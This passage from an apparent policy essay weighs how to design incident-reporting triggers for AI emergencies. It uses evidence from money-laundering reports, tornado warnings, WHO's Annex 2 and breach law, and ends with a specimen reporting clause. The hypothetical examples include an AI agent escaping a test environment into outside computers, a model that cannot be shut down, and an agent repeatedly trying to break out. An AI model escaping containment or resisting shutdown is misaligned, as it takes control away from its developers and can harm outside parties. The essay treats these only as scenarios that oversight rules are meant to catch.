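Over-reporting can also start with the duty-holders. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) for banks that must report suspected money laundering. Unlike the $10,000 cash rule, this duty depends on suspicion, so a bank has to guess which customers are criminals.

In Takáts's model, a bank monitors its customers and gets an imperfect signal about each transaction. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and it can't investigate everything. If a crime comes to light that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine. Let c be the cost of filing a report, p the probability that a transaction is criminal, and φ the fine the bank expects for an unreported crime. Filing is cheaper when

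p > c / φ

Suppose a report costs a bank $100. If the expected fine is $2,000, the bank reports anything with more than a 5% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $200,000, it reports anything above 0.05%.

Now suppose 20 of the bank's 10,000 transactions are criminal and investigators have time for 100.

| Expected fine | Transactions reported | Crimes among them | Crimes found in 100 investigations |
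|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| $200,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4 on average |

With the higher fine, the bank reports every crime, but investigators find almost none of them because they must pick reports at random. In the extreme case, the bank reports everything, so it has no reason to monitor its customers and its reports carry no information.

Takáts suggests lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $9,900 would restore the 5% threshold even with the higher fine. Developers probably have too little reason to report emergencies now, and while that is true, charging them to report would be perverse. But the model is still a reason not to rely on very large penalties to make developers report every 1% risk. It might be better to let them grade how worried they are. Reports in the model are a plain yes or no, and officials could use grades to decide which ones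 to read first. Giving a low grade would have to be safe, or cautious lawyers would mark everything urgent.

The evidence from banking is mixed. American banks filed about 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and about 523,000 in 2005. Fines also rose over that period. Takáts considers this consistent with his model, but after the attacks of September 2001 banks also had new duties and good reasons to be more vigilant. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports. But GAO found in 2020 that more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports from banks and similar businesses in investigations.

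Both findings could be true, because investigators search a database of old reports for names they already have. A report that nobody read when it was filed may help convict someone months later. Such delayed use doesn't help in an AI emergency, where somebody has to read the notification within hours.

The number of reports therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an office has ten analysts who each assess one notification a day and work 220 days a year. The office can assess 2,200 notifications a year. If five frontier developers each reported 200 near-threshold events a year, it could assess all 1,000. If the duty covered every security incident, and there were 20,000 a year, the office could assess only about one in nine.

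### Do people stop listening?

Tornado warnings offer some of the best evidence on whether false alarms dull later responses, because they are common and about three in four are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for other differences, it found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the recent share of false alarms was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher. It also found that the harm from false alarms roughly equalled the benefit of longer warning times, so forecasters couldn't save lives simply by changing how readily they issued warnings.

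Later surveys produced conflicting evidence about the mechanism. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such relationship. Both studies found that residents' impressions of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. In Lim's surveys, people who thought false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to say they would take shelter.

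It is hard to see how the false alarm rate could change residents' behaviour if they don't know what it is. They may sense the rate without being able to report it, or places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for some reason the researchers didn't measure. Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, so the effect is probably real. It seems moderate, since people still take shelter even though three out of four warnings are false.

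For the 2009 pandemic, France ordered 94 million doses of H1N1 vaccine and vaccinated about six million people. The following winter, the share of older and vulnerable people in France vaccinated against ordinary flu fell from about 60% to 52%, and it kept falling for several years. General distrust of vaccines may explain some of this decline, but the decline suggests that an alarm people consider excessive can reduce cooperation with measures only loosely related to it.

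Officials who receive AI notifications will be more like doctors whose software warns them about drug interactions than like a family deciding whether to shelter in the basement. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, though many of those alerts were clinically unimportant. Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in 2017 and found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made them 30% less likely to accept one. Repeated reminders also made them less likely to respond. An AI incident office could reduce alert fatigue by asking developers to add new events with a known cause to an existing notification, so that analysts open a new file only when something has changed.

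## Combining fixed lists with open tests

A hybrid trigger can use a fixed list for events that everyone already wants reported and an open test for everything else. The most closely studied example is Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, which governments use to decide whether an outbreak, a chemical leak or another health event "may constitute" an international emergency.

### The lists and the four questions

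Annex 2, in the version that WHO members adopted in 2024, sorts events into three groups.

| Group | Events | What the government must do |
|---|---|---|
| Always notifiable | Smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, SARS | Notify WHO of even a single case |
| Always assessed | Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, West Nile fever, and diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue | Answer four questions |
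| Anything else of potential international concern | Any other event, including one with an unknown cause | Answer the same four questions |

The questions are whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it poses a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are "yes", the government must notify. Otherwise, under WHO's original chart, the event is "not notified at this stage" and officials must reassess it when they know more.

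Requiring notification after two yeses sets a low bar. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, and 11 of those contain at least two yeses. An official who answered each question by tossing a coin would notify about 69% of the time.

Each question also has narrower questions under it, and a yes to any of these counts as a yes to the main question. Under the WHO text, an event is serious if it has caused many cases for that place and time, if it could have a high impact, or if the country needs outside help. Non-binding examples explain some of these terms. Suppose three nurses in one hospital develop a severe pneumonia that no laboratory can identify. The examples list illness among health staff under high impact and an unknown agent under unusual events, so the government has to notify even if no patient has been abroad.

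The question about trade and travel is odd because it concerns other countries' reactions, not the disease. Officials must answer yes even if the event has only led foreign journalists to ask for more information. A likely trade ban is therefore a reason to notify, although it is also the main reason a government might prefer not to.

### From three diseases to any event

The first version of the regulations, in 1951, covered cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus, according to *IHR amendments and the "pandemic agreement" an Israeli perspective* (2025). By 1981 doctors had eradicated smallpox, and only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained on the list.

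Governments began revising this list eight years before SARS, the usual explanation for why they gave it up. Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues (2007), in *Global Public Health Security*, trace the revision to outbreaks of plague in India in 1994 and Ebola in Zaire in 1995. Ebola was not on the list, though plague was. Consultations between 1995 and 1997 produced a proposal to move away from reporting specific diseases, according to a paper for the executive board of WHO. Rodier and colleagues see SARS as confirming that the old regulations did not fit most new diseases. Annex 2 would have covered the early cluster in Guangdong before anybody had named the disease, because the illness was severe and its cause unknown.

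Governments still wanted some diseases to be named. A negotiating draft that WHO circulated in January 2005 had a single chart and a separate disease list, on which an expert group had yet to advise. The version adopted that May divided the diseases into those that officials must report without answering the chart's questions and those that they must assess using the questions. SARS went into the first group, so the list now covers the emergency that the previous list had missed.

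The fixed list did not cover COVID-19, which doctors in Wuhan first found in December 2019 as a cluster of pneumonia cases with an unknown cause. One government later proposed making clusters of severe pneumonia of unknown cause always notifiable, along with clusters of any other severe infection that might pass between people. In February 2023, a WHO review committee reported that it thought the pneumonia item useful but the second item too broad, because the second item prejudged an assessment that governments have to make anyway.

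The committee also rejected a proposal to replace the four questions with a points system. An event that was unexpected, serious, clinically changed and likely to spread abroad would have scored four points, too few to require notification. It seems the proposal would have made the test look more objective while exempting events that require notification under Annex 2.

In 2024 governments added clusters of severe respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause" to Annex 2, but only to the group of events that officials must assess. This changed little, because events of unknown cause already belonged there and a cluster like the one in Wuhan would normally meet both the "unusual" and "serious" criteria. The new wording may still help an official who wants to assess a cluster when a superior doesn't.

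### What officials made of ten invented events

Most tests of Annex 2 have checked whether officials can apply it consistently. For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten short fictitious cases to 193 national focal points, the offices that deal with WHO under the regulations. Of these, 142 (74%) replied between November 2009 and January 2010. Seven public health experts judged the same cases, and the researchers used any answer given by at least five of them as the standard.

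| Experts' view | Number of events | Median share of focal points that agreed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 5 | 82% | 76–91% |
| Don't notify | 4 | 51% | 42–60% |
| No agreed view | 1 | – | – |

The remaining event was an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people. The experts disagreed about whether to notify, while 78% of the focal points would have done so. Across all ten events, the median share of focal points giving the most common answer was also 78%.

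Officials mostly recognised the events that mattered but were close to evenly divided on the others. They agreed most when common sense was enough. Nobody seriously disputed that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water mattered, but they disagreed about a moderate rise in dengue cases because the text has no threshold for the size of the rise.

The fixed list did not produce full agreement either. One of the ten events was a case of wild polio, which is always notifiable, but at most 91% of focal points answered "notify" for any of the events. At least 9% therefore failed to apply the simplest part of Annex 2, perhaps because the survey made everyone answer the four questions even for polio.

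Almost two-thirds of focal points (64%) also broke the two-yes rule at least once, which seems to have helped. The typical focal point correctly left out two of the four events that the experts would not have notified. If all focal points had followed the rule, it would have left out only one, and would not have been significantly better at identifying the events that the experts would have notified. The experts followed the rule throughout without this problem, so it is more likely that officials answered yes too readily and then used their judgement to correct the result.

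Haustein and colleagues caution that their ten cases may not represent real events, which change from day to day, and that respondents may have said "notify" because it sounds responsible. The respondents also may not have been the people who decide in practice. WHO paid for the study and employed two of its authors.

*Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) reports a separate survey of 133 focal points, 95% of which found Annex 2 always or usually useful. But even after reaching an answer, 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO, and some feared that early contact would lead to travel or trade restrictions. About half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. They also thought Annex 2 worked less well for unfamiliar events. While 88% called it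 fully relevant to smallpox, only about 45% said the same of chemical contamination. An AI trigger would probably have the same weakness if its drafters had only cyberattacks in mind.

### A test on 175 past events

Agreement among officials doesn't show that they are right. To test whether they are, researchers treat a trigger like a medical screening test and use three measures. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the trigger catches. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it leaves out. The positive predictive value is the share of notifications that concern a true emergency.

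In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues applied Annex 2 to 175 past events, such as new pathogens and new kinds of drug resistance. One investigator answered the four questions using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see those answers, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern.

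| | Truly of concern | Not of concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 2 requires notification | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Annex 2 does not | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

Annex 2 would have required notification of 44 of the 46 events that were truly of concern, a sensitivity of 95.6%. It would have excluded 49 of the other 129 events, a specificity of 38%. Of the 124 notifications it would have required, 35% were for events truly of concern.

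The investigator's answers matched the experts' on some questions much better than on others:

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Serious impact | 49.7% |
| Unusual or unexpected | 58.3% |
| International spread | 81.1% |
| Travel or trade restrictions | 96% |

The investigator did no better than chance at judging seriousness, which is a bad sign for any AI trigger that relies on the word "serious", such as the one in the US–China channel. The 96% score on restrictions is less impressive than it looks, because if only 4% of the events had led to restrictions, someone who always answered no would also have scored 96%.

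Edelstein and colleagues suggest tightening the questions on seriousness and unusualness if WHO ever needs fewer reports. They would not do so yet, because governments send few reports and missing an emergency is worse than reading a needless report.

The study is partly circular. The experts said whether each event had been serious, had been unusual, had spread abroad and had led to restrictions, rather than judging directly whether it was an emergency. Any two yes answers made an event "truly of concern". A disaster that none of the four questions covers would therefore have counted as correctly excluded under Annex 2, so the true sensitivity may be lower than 95.6%. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 90% to 100%.

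On the other hand, the specificity estimate may be too low, because the investigator applied the questions rigidly to every event, while a real official would first discard the obviously minor ones. The sample also contained only emerging diseases, so it provides little evidence about chemical or radiation accidents. The investigator also faced no pressure from ministers to keep quiet.

An earlier British exercise fits the view that ordinary events produce fewer notifications. Morris, Ward and Nicoll (2004), in *Proposed new International Health Regulations 2005*, tested a draft of the chart. According to Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, the investigators used the 30 events that had been important enough for the national health bulletin of England and Wales in 2003. The draft required notification of 12 of them (40%,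 compared with 71% in the later study), including every event that the investigators considered a potential emergency.

### When true emergencies are rare

About a quarter of the events in Edelstein and colleagues' sample were truly of concern. If emergencies are rarer than that, a smaller share of notifications will be correct, even if the trigger works just as well.

Let s be the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the base rate, which is the share of all assessed events that are true emergencies. The positive predictive value is then

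sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b))

The top of the fraction is the share of events that are correctly notified emergencies, and the bottom is the share of all events that lead to a notification. Suppose officials assess 10,000 events and 1 in 100 is a true emergency. Annex 2 would require notification of about 96 of the 100 emergencies and 62% of the other 9,900 events (6,138), so only about 1.5% of the notifications would be for true emergencies.

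A more specific trigger would help a great deal:

| Specificity | Notifications | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 6,234 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 1,086 | 8.8% |
| 99% | 195 | 49% |

The sensitivity is 95.6% in every row, which is generous, since a drafter who narrows a trigger will usually lose some real emergencies too.

How much the low figure of 1.5% matters depends on the number of events. If five AI developers assessed a total of 1,000 events a year and ten were emergencies, the same trigger would produce about 623 notifications. An office able to read 2,200 a year could read them all and would miss only about one emergency every two years. If the developers assessed 20,000 events, the office would receive almost 12,500 notifications and could read fewer than one in five. Baker and Fidler expected WHO to decide that most notified events were not emergencies, because governments had deliberately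 favoured sensitivity. That choice is reasonable for a well-staffed office and a handful of developers, but much less so for thousands of companies that merely use AI.

### Catch-alls, examples, presumptions and exemptions

Annex 2 is one of several ways to combine a rule with a standard. The simplest is a list that ends with a catch-all, such as "theft of model weights, loss of control or any other serious incident". Courts tend to read the general words as covering only things that resemble the listed ones. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court considered a law against transporting stolen vehicles that named cars, lorries and motorcycles and added "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle had been convicted over a stolen aeroplane, but the Court decided that the law did not cover it because the wording brought to mind vehicles that move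 on land. A developer could similarly argue that a chatbot encouraging self-harm is nothing like stolen weights. Drafters can block this argument by adding "whether or not similar", but the catch-all is then as hard to apply over a weekend as any other standard.

An open test with listed examples states the standard first and uses the examples to explain it. For instance, American copyright law allows fair use for purposes "such as criticism, comment, news reporting". In *Catalogs* (2015), Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein treat such lists as a form of law distinct from both rules and standards. A catalog, in their sense, names specific items with an obvious common feature and lets courts add others that share it. They argue that it can give people certainty with less effort than a full set of rules requires, while restraining judges more than a bare standard does.

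Their argument relies on two conditions that AI triggers may not meet. First, somebody has to add items to the list in public, but nobody publishes decisions about AI incidents. Second, the items on the list must have an obvious common feature. Cars and lorries do, but it is harder to say what stolen weights, a deceptive model and help with a bioweapon have in common, apart from being dangerous.

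Examples can also narrow a test by accident. In one case in the survey of focal points, officials were divided on whether a SARS-like pneumonia that had killed health workers posed a significant risk of international spread. Haustein and colleagues noticed that the examples in Annex 2 mostly concern circumstances, such as a patient's recent travel, rather than how easily the disease spreads. An official who relied on the examples might conclude that there was no significant risk until an infected person travelled. Adding more examples may not solve this problem. According to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, WHO added worked scenarios to its guidance after a consultation in October 2008, a year before the survey began.

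A presumptive rule treats an event as notifiable unless the duty-holder shows otherwise. Under American health privacy rules since 2013, a hospital that improperly discloses patients' data must treat the disclosure as a notifiable breach unless it can show a low probability that the data were compromised. It has to consider at least four factors, including whether anybody actually obtained or viewed the data. The previous version required notice only if there was a significant risk of harm, and the health department changed it partly because some companies had applied a higher threshold than the department intended.

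This shift in the burden of proof would settle the escaped-agent case, because the developer can't show that its agent copied nothing. The weakness is that the hospital judges its own rebuttal and the department sees the reasoning only if it asks, whereas under the EU's presumption about large models the provider has to persuade the Commission. A hospital also has up to 60 days, enough time for a proper investigation. In an AI emergency, a developer could spend the whole warning period preparing its rebuttal, so it would be better to require the notification first and let the developer withdraw it later.

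A safe harbour guarantees that events of a certain kind need no notification. Most American states exempt encrypted data from their data breach laws, since a thief usually can't read it, but many of them withdraw the exemption if the thief also steals the key. Exempting a kind of emergency by mistake is more dangerous than forgetting to list it, because the open test may still catch an unlisted emergency but can't catch an exempt one. However, a safe harbour can greatly reduce false alarms, which a list of notifiable events can't do.

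### A specimen trigger for AI

The following text is an illustration, not an existing or proposed law. It is a duty for a developer to notify its own government.

> (1) A developer must notify the authority within 24 hours of learning that: (a) an AI agent has left a test environment and entered a computer outside the developer's control; (b) someone has copied the weights of one of its models without permission; or (c) it cannot shut down a model it was running. (2) A developer must also notify the authority within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect that any other event involving its models may cause serious harm in another country, whether or not the event resembles those in clause 1. Missing logs count as grounds if the developer knows a model has acted outside its control. This clause does not apply if complete logs show the event stayed inside the developer's own network.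 (3) Under clause 2, events count as one if they occur within 30 days of each other and involve the same model or the same suspected cause. (4) The authority must review clause 1 by 1 December 2027 and every year after that. Each item stays in force until the legislature changes it.

Like the eight criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the list covers stolen weights and loss of control without requiring proof of harm. It also sets no numerical thresholds, so a developer can't stay below one by counting a single escape as four smaller incidents.

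In the escaped-agent case, the engineers confirm on Monday morning that the agent entered outside computers. Item (a) applies at once, whether the agent entered forty computers or one and whatever the three organisations lost. The developer has until Tuesday morning to notify. If Washington and Beijing adopted the same item for their channel, the two officials who disagreed about "significant" harm would not need to settle that disagreement to know whether the item applied.

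Item (a) would not settle the matter if the agent had been working for a customer instead of in a test. The developer would then have to apply clause 2. The missing logs would count as grounds, so the developer should still notify, but its lawyers could argue that any harm would not be "serious". Drafters could extend item (a) to every agent that enters a computer without permission, but that would require a report each time a customer's agent used an old password that it should not have had.

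The list is cheap to apply but saves less in legal costs than it appears to, because any unlisted event still has to go through the open test, and most unusual events are unlisted. In the earlier invented figures, an open test costs $4.5 million for 200 events, including $20,000 of advice on each, and a specific clause costs $200,000 to draft. Suppose the list covers 20 of those events and the exemption for events inside the developer's own network covers another 140. The remaining 40 would still need the open test, with $800,000 of advice.

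| Trigger | Drafting | Advice | Deciding the emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open test alone | – | $4.0 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Open test and list | $0.6 million | $3.6 million | $0.5 million | $4.7 million |
| Open test, list and exemption | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $0.5 million | $2.1 million |

On these figures, the list slightly raises the cost and the exemption more than halves it. The case for the list has to be its speed and its ability to catch events that a developer might otherwise talk itself out of reporting.

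The fixed list also produces false alarms. Item (a), for example, covers an agent that opens 5,000 idle machines and does nothing else. If only one of the 20 listed events is a real emergency, the other 19 reports cost developers $19 million at $1 million each. Where early notice would prevent $200 million of damage, the list must raise the chance of a timely report by nearly ten percentage points to justify that cost. If confidentiality and legal protection cut the cost of a false alarm to $100,000, an increase of one percentage point is enough.

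The exemption means the government gets fewer early warnings. An agent that tries 50 times to break out of a test network and fails does no immediate harm, but officials would probably want to know about it, and under the specimen reporting it is voluntary. A developer can use the exemption only if its logs are complete, which at least gives it a reason to keep good ones.

Under the aggregation clause, developers have to keep a register of minor events, or nobody will notice that six small intrusions in a month had the same cause. Counting events by model helps while the cause is unknown, because the developer normally knows which model it was running.

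The yearly review takes staff time and gives companies a regular chance to lobby for a shorter list. Because items stay in force until the legislature acts, a deadlock can keep a bad item in place for years. Reviewers will need to know how many reports each item produced, how many of those mattered, and what the open test caught. An event that the open test catches repeatedly probably belongs on the list.
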